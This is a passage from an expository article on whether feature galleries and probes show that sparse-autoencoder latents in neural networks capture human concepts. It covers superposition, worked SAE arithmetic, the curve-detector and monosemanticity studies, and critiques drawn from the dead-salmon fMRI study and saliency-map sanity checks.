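# Probes and Feature Galleries as Evidence That Learned Features Are Interpretable

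## Learned decompositions, probes and feature galleries

Researchers offer feature galleries and probes as evidence that a neural network's internal activity represents concepts a person would recognise. A feature gallery shows selected parts of that activity, each with a label and some inputs that activate it strongly. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one concept from the activity, such as whether a text is in French. Both belong to interpretability, the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do. In work on language models, researchers often use them alongside sparse autoencoders, which split the internal activity into thousands or millions of parts.

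The evidence has to be indirect. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that engineers choose how a network trains but not what it learns. There is therefore no list of the network's concepts to check a label against. Chanin (2026) starts from the same problem in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of evaluation methods, noting that nobody knows the "true features" of a language model.

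### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for every token. This vector is called the activation, and its length is the layer's number of dimensions. Image models similarly compute activations for patches of a picture.

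The obvious place to look for meaning is a single neuron, which is one number in the list. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to a single feature monosemantic.

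One explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to pass five synthetic features through two dimensions and varied how often each feature was absent. When all five were usually present, the network represented each of the two most important features in its own dimension and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

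Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is present, each neighbouring feature also appears faintly present, at about 0.31 of full strength. This effect, called interference, does little harm while features are rare. If each feature is present on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, any given pair appears together on only 1% of inputs. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*.

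Superposition would explain why neurons are so often polysemantic, since features that outnumber the neurons have to share them. But it remains a hypothesis for large language models, as Barez and colleagues stress, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a network with one on/off neuron and four equally common input features, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the network can predict A's token with certainty but has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

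Superposition comes with a second assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, under which a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. Counterexamples to the strong version have accumulated. Some models, for example, represent the days of the week in a circle and numbers for addition in a spiral. The weak version is hard to refute, and a success with one feature in one model implies little about the next. This uncertainty applies to any method that searches only for directions.

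### The sparse autoencoder

If features are directions and few are present at once, one can try to recover them from a large sample of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network for this job. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write its basic form in three lines, where $x$ is an activation:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D\,h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1$$

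The first line, the encoder, multiplies the activation by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies the function ReLU, which replaces negative results with zero. The entries of $h$ are the latents, and they usually far outnumber the dimensions of $x$. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of directions, one per latent. These directions are the columns of $W_D$ and form the dictionary. The third line is the loss that training reduces, which is the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' values. Raising $\lambda$ makes the descriptions sparser but the reconstruction worse. The directions normally have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions to match, without making anything sparser. Neither term of the loss measures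 whether the latents correspond to concepts or whether people can understand them.

Many papers call the latents themselves "features". Keeping the words apart helps, because whether a latent captures a feature is the point in dispute.

A made-up example with two dimensions and three latents shows the arithmetic. The directions are (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for legal language and (−0.6, −0.8) for computer code. The encoder uses these directions as its weights, all constants are zero, and $\lambda = 0.1$.

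| Token from | $x$ | Before ReLU | Latents $h$ | Rebuilt $\hat{x}$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a French novel | (2, 0) | (2, 0, −1.2) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |
| a line of code | (−3, −4) | (−3, −4, 5) | (0, 0, 5) | (−3, −4) | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| a French comment in code | (−1, −4) | (−1, −4, 3.8) | (0, 0, 3.8) | (−2.28, −3.04) | 2.56 + 0.38 = 2.94 |

The first coordinate of $x$ changes for both French and code, so it is polysemantic on its own, whereas separate latents represent the two. The penalty keeps the description of the French novel simple. Latent values of 2.6, 0.8 and 1 would also rebuild (2, 0) exactly, but with a higher loss of 0.44. The penalty also tends to make standard SAEs understate how strongly a feature is present. Here, a value of 1.95 for the French latent would give a slightly lower loss than the exact value of 2.

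In the bottom row, French is present but its latent does not activate. Setting French to 2 and code to 5 would give an exact description with a loss of only 0.7, but a single multiplication followed by ReLU does not produce those values with these weights. Bricken and colleagues preferred this kind of weak encoder partly because it scales to very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger algorithm could recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot access.

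Real dictionaries are much bigger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. Roughly 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

### What a gallery entry contains

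Training produces numbered latents without names. People work out what a latent might capture by looking at where it fires, and a gallery entry collects the information they need to do this. The public website Neuronpedia hosts entries for dozens of open models and lets users search over 50 million latents and other vectors. The example here is its page for latent 20156, one of 131,072 in a dictionary for layer 9 of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT.

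GPT-4o-mini labeled this latent "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code", while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled it "dashboard". A sentence about a car's dashboard should activate the latent if the shorter label is right, but not if the longer one is.

The top-activating examples appear below the label. These are passages on which the latent takes its highest values, with colour marking the strength at each token. For a well-known latent that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, Templeton and colleagues printed passages drawn from the 20 strongest inputs in their dataset. The label usually comes from these examples too. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains that the site's operators show the top activations to a language model and ask it what the latent is about, and *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) describes much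 the same procedure. A label's agreement with its examples therefore doesn't independently confirm that the label is right. Some entries also include an autointerp score, which measures how well a language model can use the label to predict where the latent fires.

An activation histogram shows how often the latent fires at each strength, including the weak firings that the top examples leave out. The entry also gives the share of tokens on which the latent fires at all, which is 0.003% for the dashboard latent. The site draws its displays from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in all, so that share amounts to roughly 90 firings.

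The last item is the list of output tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The dashboard latent raises the scores of "Dashboard", "dashboard" and "dashboards" most, by up to 2.17, followed by fragments such as "ashboard" and "Dash". It lowers the scores of unrelated tokens such as "wine" and "Bitter" by at most 0.36. Bricken and colleagues calculate such lists from the network's weights by following a latent's direction straight to the output. This leaves out little in the one-layer model they studied, but in a deep network it skips whatever the later layers do.

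### Probes

A gallery starts from a latent and asks what concept it matches. Probing goes the other way: the researcher picks a concept, collects examples with and without it, and trains a classifier to tell them apart from the network's internal numbers. A linear probe is the simplest sort. It computes

$$p(x) = \sigma(w\cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from the training examples and $p(x)$ is the estimated probability that the concept is present. The researcher then measures how well the probe does on examples it has not seen.

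Accuracy, the share of correct answers, depends on the threshold for a yes. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is measured without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random scoring gives 0.5 on average. For example, if three positive examples score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negative ones score 0.5 and 0.2, five of the six positive-negative pairs are in the right order, and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

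What a probe detects depends on its negative examples. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of the concept "is a politician". If the dataset contains only people's names, a probe can't distinguish politicians from political content in general, and if the negatives are random tokens, it can't distinguish politicians from people in general. A probe's accuracy also depends on how the concept is worded. Lee and colleagues recount a study of a network trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes for black versus white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" versus "yours" reached 99%.

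Researchers train probes on either raw activations $x$ or latents $h$, and the results mean different things. A probe on raw activations can weight and combine every dimension of the layer. If it succeeds, the concept is linearly readable from that layer, but the probe doesn't use a dictionary or test any latent. Since the encoder computes $h$ from $x$, the latents hold no information that the activation lacks, although they may make it easier to use. A probe that draws on thousands of latents provides little evidence about any one of them.

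Sparse probing therefore limits the probe to a few inputs. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it for neurons, and others carried it over to SAEs. Finding the best possible set of *k* inputs is computationally hard, so researchers use a shortcut, which Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, state as follows. With $T_1$ the training examples that have the concept, $T_0$ those that lack it, and $h_{j,i}$ the value of latent $i$ on example $j$, keep the *k* latents with the largest

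$$\left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j\in T_1}h_{j,i}-\frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j\in T_0}h_{j,i}\right|$$

and train an ordinary linear probe on those. In words: choose the latents whose average activation differs most between the two classes. The rule is crude. Take ten positive examples and two latents that never fire on negatives. A latent that fires at 30 on a single positive has a difference of 3, and beats a latent that fires at 2 on all ten, though the loser is the far better classifier.

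With *k* = 1, the probe tests a single latent. Karvonen and colleagues focus on this setting because a concept is easiest for a person to interpret when one latent captures it. Chanin ran sparse probes on a dictionary of about 65,000 latents for the small model Gemma-2-2b, using 113 two-class datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled. Average accuracy was 0.763 with one latent and 0.800 with five. The sparse-probing score was the most reliable of the benchmark scores in Chanin's audit.

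### Five claims about one latent

A phrase like "the model has a dashboard feature" bundles together several claims, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | For the dashboard latent | Gallery | Probe on the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The label fits: it fires on dashboards and little else | Direct, for the inputs on display | Direct, for the labelled examples |
| Typicality | Most of the other 131,071 latents are as clear | Only if the entries are a random sample | No |
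| Origin | The network learned the feature in training | No | No |
| Uniqueness | A second training run of the SAE finds it again | No | No |
| Use | The network's output depends on it | A hint, from the promoted tokens | No |

A description of the latent can be assessed for specificity and sensitivity. Specificity is the share of the latent's firings that occur on discussions of dashboards, and sensitivity is the share of such discussions on which the latent fires. (Statisticians call these precision and recall, and use "specificity" for something else.) Top-activating examples provide evidence only about specificity, and only for the latent's strongest activations. They can't reveal passages about dashboards on which the latent didn't fire, because the display excludes them. A probe's dataset includes such passages if someone thought to collect them.

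A good probe average over 113 concepts means that many of those concepts have a matching latent. It doesn't show that such latents are typical, because the average doesn't measure how many of the 131,072 latents match any concept.

A feature's origin needs its own test because a latent could respond to the word "dashboard" without the network having learned anything about dashboards. The tokenizer already gives the word a token, so even a network with random weights receives a distinct input whenever it appears. Testing origin requires running the same analysis on a null model, which is a version of the system without the structure in question. To test uniqueness, a second dictionary must be trained from a different random start.

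The tokens a latent promotes suggest how the network uses it, but Bricken and colleagues describe ways they can overstate its effect. The weights may be too small to matter at the activation strengths that actually occur, or the latent may fire only where other influences have already made those tokens very unlikely. The direct test is to intervene by removing or raising the latent inside the running network and watching the output.

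Researchers who publish large dictionaries tend to take clear galleries and good probe scores as evidence that networks learn concepts people can understand. Critics reply that such results are too easy to get, since a search through enough latents will turn up some that look meaningful whether or not the network learned the concepts in their labels. Others care less about how a latent looks than about whether changing it alters the output as expected and whether the dictionary beats simpler tools at a practical task.

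## The case that galleries and probes reveal real concepts

Researchers who rely on galleries and probes usually start from the claim that at least some of what a network learns matches a concept a person can name. One example that holds up under testing is enough to establish this, however long it took to find.

### Curve detectors

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, made this argument about image models at a time when many researchers doubted it. Some sceptics thought that networks recognise objects mostly by texture, and others that researchers had misread the neurons that seemed meaningful. Against someone who denies that meaningful features exist at all, a single solid counterexample is decisive. Olah and colleagues offered a family of neurons in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. Each neuron fires on curved lines in one orientation, and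 together they cover the full circle. Nothing in the training rewarded a neuron for detecting curves. They gave seven arguments:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Images optimised from scratch to make the neuron fire | They contain curves |
| Photographs on which it fires | Strong firings come from curves in the expected orientation, moderate ones from less perfect curves |
| Artificial drawings | It fires near its own orientation, and not strongly on straight lines or sharp corners |
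| Rotated photographs | Its firing fades as the neuron for the next orientation takes over |
| The weights leading into it | They amount to a procedure for detecting curves |
| The later neurons that use it | They detect things made of curves, such as circles and spirals |
| Weights set by hand to follow the same procedure | The artificial neurons behave much like the originals |

A gallery of photographs could mislead on its own. *Curve Detectors* notes that many of the photographs that most activate one curve-detecting neuron show clocks, so someone with only the gallery might label it "clocks". Drawings of plain curves can show whether the neuron responds to curves or to clocks, and some of them raised activations to 24 standard deviations above the average.

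Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the article, also hand-sorted over 800 images from across the neuron's full range of activations, without seeing how strongly each one activated it. Strong activations reliably came from curves, but the neuron fires weakly far more often than strongly. When images are weighted by activation, clear and imperfect curves account for 55% of the total. The article attributes the rest to noise and labelling errors, including faint curves that Cammarata missed. This explanation is plausible, but it is also the one most favourable to the label.

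The evidence from the weights is harder to explain away. Simpler curve detectors in the previous layer excite a curve neuron at each point along the arc where their orientation matches the curve's, and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes artificial curve neurons built on this principle, which approximated the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

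Olah and colleagues accept that a curve detector might have a rare second trigger. They argue that their evidence meets the standard neuroscientists apply to biological neurons, and that it can be refuted, since anyone who understands how the neuron works should be able to predict what changing a weight will do. They answer the complaint that such work is too qualitative by noting that the discovery of cells was qualitative too.

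InceptionV1 also has polysemantic neurons, including one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers used dictionary learning to extend the argument to networks with many such neurons.

### The Arabic-script latent

Bricken and colleagues call the first part of their study an existence proof. They took a language model with a single layer, which contains a block of 512 neurons, and trained a dictionary of 4,096 latents on that block's activations. For a few chosen latents they tried to establish five things:

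1. When the latent fires, the concept is usually present (specificity).
2. When the concept is present, the latent usually fires (sensitivity).
3. The latent affects the model's output in a way that fits the label.
4. The latent doesn't correspond to any single neuron.
5. A dictionary for a second model contains a similar latent.

Their fullest example is a latent for Arabic script, which Persian and Urdu also use. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, gives Arabic script its own blocks, so software can recognise it without human judgement. Bricken and colleagues built a detector that scores a string $s$ by

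$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{Arabic script})}{P(s)},$$

which is positive when the string is more likely in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, over 600 times its normal share. Arabic script accounts for 25% of the tokens on which the latent barely fires and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5.

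Luck can't explain why ten of a latent's firings would all fall on Arabic script, even after a search through the whole dictionary. If the firings had nothing to do with script, the chance of this happening with ten taken from unrelated documents would be 0.0013¹⁰, or about 10⁻²⁹. The chance of finding such a latent among 4,096 would still be below 10⁻²⁵. This rules out only coincidence, and the latent might still reflect the text going into the network rather than anything the network learned.

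The latent is less sensitive than it is specific. In a set of random examples, it failed to fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-" (meaning "the"), where a different Arabic latent fired instead. When the tokenizer splits a character in two, the latent typically fires only on the last piece. Over 40 million tokens, its activation has a correlation of 0.74 with the detector, which reflects both specificity and sensitivity.

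The latent's effect on the output is the strongest evidence, because the sparse autoencoder was trained only on activations, without information about how the model used them. If the latent only mirrored a pattern in the text, there would be no reason to expect it to promote the matching tokens. This one mainly promotes Arabic characters and fragments of them. When the researchers removed it from the running model, predictions of Arabic text got worse, while predictions of punctuation shared with other scripts improved. They also gave the model the numbers 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value, and the model generated text that fitted the label.

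No single neuron responds to the same inputs as the latent. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, with the same design and training data but a different random initialization, yielded a matching latent, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two.

Bricken and colleagues ran the same tests on three more latents. One fires on base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits.

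| Latent | Correlation with its detector | Correlation with its match in the second model | Why latent and detector disagree, according to Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 | Other latents cover some prefixes and partial characters |
| DNA sequences | 0.80 | 0.92 | The detector misses sequences containing spaces or punctuation |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 | Another latent may cover the first part of split characters |
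| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 | The detector also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent |

The explanations in the last column have some support. In all but two of the displayed cases where the DNA latent and its detector disagreed, the text was a DNA sequence. But a label becomes hard to refute if we can always attribute the occurrences its latent misses to a neighbouring latent. Bricken and colleagues put more weight on specificity, because a latent that fires on only some Arabic text can still be monosemantic.

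### From chosen latents to typical ones

Bricken and colleagues call these four latents "cherry-picked" because they chose contexts that software can easily recognise. Before testing the dictionary more broadly, they set aside 168 latents that never fired in 100 million examples and 292 that fired on fewer than one in a million, together about 11% of the dictionary. They say elsewhere that almost none of the very rare latents in their dictionaries are interpretable, so the results below apply only to the other 89%.

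Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated a random set of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The team divided each unit's range of activations into equal intervals and sampled from all of them, because many polysemantic neurons look clear if you inspect only their top examples. Jermyn gave up to 3 points for confidence in his interpretation, 5 for how well it fitted the examples, 3 for how well it fitted the promoted tokens and 3 for how specific it was. He scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 out of 14 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he couldn't form a hypothesis.

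The gap is large, and the blinding guards against simple favouritism, but one person, who had helped write the scoring rules, did the scoring. The sample is also smaller than the number of intervals suggests, since each latent or neuron contributed about two and a half intervals on average.

The researchers used the language model Claude to cover more of the dictionary. Claude read 49 examples for a latent and wrote an explanation. In a separate session, it used only that explanation to predict the latent's activations on 60 passages. The predictions were clearly better for latents than for neurons. Claude also used the same explanation to judge whether the latent would promote a given output token. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This test excluded the ten most strongly promoted tokens because Claude had used them to write the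 explanation.

The latents do less well in an appendix, where the researchers reweighted the scores because the 60 passages contain far more firings than ordinary text does. Many latents' scores fell close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. This happened because latents fire so rarely that false alarms can outnumber true firings even when an explanation is seldom wrong. If a latent fires on one token in 10,000 and its explanation wrongly predicts a firing on one in 1,000, there are ten false alarms for every real firing. Bricken and colleagues see this as a drawback of the weighting, which also rewards explanations that almost always predict zero. But the result also suggests that many explanations were too imprecise to pick out a latent's firings in ordinary text.

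Clear latents might also capture only a small part of what the network does. When the researchers replaced the block's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the block normally provides. With 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5%. They advise caution about these percentages because a newly trained model with a much smaller block can reach similar ones.

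Most latents had at least a rough counterpart in the second model. The median correlation with the closest match was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication appears alongside the paper, trained a sparse autoencoder on another one-layer model and also found that a significant fraction of its latents were interpretable. But more than half of the autoencoder's latents fired very rarely, and almost all of these had the same encoder direction. That direction reappeared from different random starts, which convinced Nanda that it was a real property of the model. He couldn't work out what it meant, though, so reproducing a direction isn't enough to show that it represents a concept.

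### A network with shuffled weights

To test whether the features come from training, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their model, which kept the values but removed the arrangement that training had produced. They then trained a new dictionary on the shuffled model's activations.

Many of the new latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not sensibly interpret them. The researchers concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. The Arabic latent fits that conclusion because it fires on many different tokens.

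The automated scores were mixed. The median autointerp score was higher for the shuffled network than for the trained one. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the single-token latents, which are trivial to predict once the explanation names the token. Among the remaining latents, the trained network's scored higher, while the shuffled network's scored about as well as ordinary polysemantic neurons. Jermyn's ratings also favoured the trained network, but the rubric gives credit for sensible promoted tokens, which random output weights can't provide. In the test on promoted tokens, the shuffled network's median was 50%, no better than guessing.

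A high autointerp score is therefore poor evidence that a latent came from a trained network. The better evidence in this experiment is that the trained network's latents respond to broader contexts and have matching effects on the output. Researchers have since repeated the comparison on larger models.

### Abstract features in a production model

A one-layer model learns little beyond shallow patterns in text, so its latents can't show whether dictionaries also capture abstract ideas. Templeton and colleagues studied that question in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in commercial use.

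Like the earlier *Towards Monosemanticity*, *Scaling Monosemanticity* begins with the claim that some latents are interpretable and leaves the claim that most are for later. Its first four example latents fire on the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. The paper states that these were chosen because they were straightforward to interpret and are not representative. It tests them for specificity and influence on behaviour, two of the five tests used in the earlier study.

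Unicode characters can't be used to identify a discussion of neuroscience, so another language model, Claude 3 Opus, did the scoring. It rated roughly 1,000 activations of each latent on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text that activated the latent). Strong activations scored consistently high and weaker ones lower. The researchers also checked a number of examples by hand. They found sensitivity harder to measure, because it is difficult to collect an unbiased sample of text about a concept. As a basic check, they used the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In every language, the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent.

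This result is hard to attribute to individual tokens, since the languages share few of them. The four latents also fire on relevant pictures, even though the dictionaries were trained only on activations from text.

The most carefully tested example is a latent that fires on errors in code. Researchers first noticed it firing on a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in a short Python program, so it could have been a latent for Python, for typing errors or for that particular misspelling. It also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages and on division by zero, where nothing is misspelled, but it did not fire on typing errors in English prose.

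They then changed its value. Raising it on correct code led Claude to produce an error message, and pushing it far below zero on faulty code led Claude to give the output of the corrected program. When the bridge latent was set to ten times its usual maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Interesting effects typically required values outside a latent's normal range, so these results show what a latent can do more clearly than what it does in ordinary use.

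In a broader comparison, Templeton and colleagues ran the same kind of automated test as in the one-layer study on 100 random latents and 100 random neurons. The latents were significantly more interpretable on average, and their activations scored significantly higher for specificity. A manual check of 50 of each also favored the latents. The latents weren't copies of neurons, since 82% of a random sample had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in any earlier layer. These results show that latents are more interpretable than neurons, though that is a weak standard if most neurons are polysemantic. They don't establish what share of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary is interpretable.

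In a smaller experiment, displaying a direction's top-activating examples didn't always make it look meaningful. For several concepts, the researchers made a direction by subtracting the average activation on one or two texts without the concept from the average on one or two texts with it. They displayed these directions in the same way as the latents and couldn't interpret any of them. The control is weak because directions built from so few texts are bound to be noisy.

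The dictionaries also contain latents related to deception, bias and dangerous content. Templeton and colleagues caution against reading much into these, since a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. They also say they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the latents faithfully capture the model's computations.

### Concepts chosen in advance

People write gallery labels after looking at the examples, so they may imagine a concept that fits. Probes can reduce this problem because the researcher names a concept first, then finds a latent that seems to match and checks the match on new examples. A sparse autoencoder trains without labels, so it has no information about which concepts a researcher will later choose. This procedure tests the idea that latents capture human concepts, because the match could fail on the new examples. The single-latent probes in Chanin's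 audit provide this kind of evidence.

Researchers sometimes find the same concept independently with a gallery and with a probe. Gurnee and colleagues had used probes to locate neurons, including one for French text and one for prime factors. Bricken and colleagues then found latents resembling these two neurons without looking for either concept in training.

Templeton and colleagues searched more systematically. They listed 100 to 200 items in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and looked for a latent specific to each item. Whether one existed depended closely on how often the word appeared in text. For all three dictionaries, the chance of finding one passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of latents that ever fire. The largest dictionary has about 12 million such latents, so a concept had to appear roughly once in every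 12 million tokens to have a 50% chance of its own latent.

This regularity would be surprising if the matches were accidents of labelling. But it doesn't show whether the concepts belong to the network or only to the text, because word frequency shapes both. The search also missed concepts the model clearly had. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

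*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Gujral and colleagues of ESM2, a model that reads chains of amino acids much as a language model reads text. The study found that individual latents were strongly associated with biological functions recorded in the protein database UniProt. An amino-acid sequence doesn't state what the protein does, so a latent that follows function can't just be matching a label in the input. But with many latents and many functions to compare, some associations would appear by chance, so the strength of the evidence depends on how the researchers allowed for that. For images, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) cites several studies that recovered interpretable concept directions from CLIP, a model that links pictures with text.

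Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a human concept as a set of inputs and ask how well it lines up with a set defined by the model. They distinguish detection, separation and approximation as increasingly strong kinds of learning. They also work out when one latent can represent a concept and when several are needed. On this view, a dictionary can have learned a concept even if the best single latent scores poorly, since the concept may be spread over a group of latents.

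*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) gives the strongest recent restatement of this position, and separates a statistical argument from a semantic one. The statistical argument is that sparse autoencoders outperformed the baselines, which the paper calls strong evidence that sparse linear features fit the activations well. This could be true even if no one could understand the features. The semantic argument is that the features are nevertheless remarkably interpretable, at least compared with those from any other method that finds linear features without labels. The training objective doesn't reward interpretability, so this result needs an explanation, and the simplest is that the network uses concepts similar to ours.

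Other surveys of the evidence are more cautious. Barez and colleagues say only that latents fire selectively, which suggests they are sensitive to specific concepts. Chiaburu and colleagues call the results so far inconclusive, and point out that a dictionary can be large, sparse and made of nearly perpendicular directions without matching any human concept. The semantic argument therefore depends on how well researchers can measure interpretability. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees* cites automated scores and inspection by eye as its evidence for the argument.

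## The case that these tests are too easy to pass

Critics of this evidence argue that a positive result counts only if the same analysis gives a negative result when there is nothing to find. Their best-known example comes from brain imaging.

### The dead salmon

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what each person was feeling. Functional MRI divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records a signal related to blood flow in each. The researchers tested every voxel for a difference in signal between the periods with photographs and the periods without. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 showed a significant difference, and several of these formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

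The threshold was p < 0.001, which a voxel with no real effect passes one time in a thousand, so about eight of the 8,064 voxels should pass by chance. If the voxels were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁶⁴, or 99.97%. But neighbouring voxels have similar signals, so false positives tend to clump together, which makes them look more like an active brain region.

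Statisticians have standard corrections for running many tests. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so an overall error rate of 5% would require p < 0.000006 in each voxel. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict methods. One limits the chance of any false positive, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the results. With either method, no voxels remained significant, even when they relaxed the limit to 25%.

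Many neuroscientists were not correcting for multiple comparisons. In a later journal version of their study, Bennett and colleagues reported that 74% of 260 relevant fMRI studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had done so, compared with only 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about correction.

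The salmon served as a null model. Correcting for the number of tests was enough there because the apparent signal was noise. This kind of correction doesn't help when a method responds to something real but unrelated to what the network learned.

### Saliency maps and falsifiable claims

Saliency maps have this second problem. They highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that such a map should change if the network's learned weights are destroyed. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random values block by block, starting from the output. The maps from two methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, changed as they should, but the maps from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however much of the network was random.

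Some methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Someone judging by eye could easily have missed the change, because people expect the bird's outline to matter and accept a map that shows it. Adebayo and colleagues also found that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

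In a further test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had learned to recognise it.

A failed check doesn't always mean the method is bad, however. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports tests on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted the correct object, and its maps for the trained network looked different from its maps for a random one. Whether a method passes therefore depends partly on the images.

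Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, used saliency maps and studies of single neurons to argue that researchers relied too much on intuition and too rarely stated what result would prove them wrong. One of their examples is a neuron in a language model whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers removed the neuron, the model still detected sentiment almost as well.

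Leavitt and Morcos improve a claim in steps to show what a better one looks like. The claim that neurons responding to particular features are the "foundation" of a network is too vague to refute. The claim that such neurons exist is refutable but weak, since some might exist by chance. A better claim is that removing them lowers accuracy. The strongest version is that removing a curve neuron will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how strongly the neuron responds to curves. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, and an experiment to decide between them.

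A gallery supports only the weak claim that such units exist. Leavitt and Morcos allow that showing existence can be informative when there is strong prior evidence against it. This partly justifies the use of curve detectors as evidence in *Zoom In*, because some people doubted that meaningful features existed at all. It justifies new galleries less, now that few researchers hold that view. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that intervention-based work comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard, though the hypotheses in such work are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

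### Sentiment in a random network

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) gave BERT, a widely studied language model, random weights, so that it had learned nothing. They ran 300 film reviews from IMDb through it and averaged each layer's activations over the tokens of each review. Then they looked for signs that the network represented whether a review was positive or negative.

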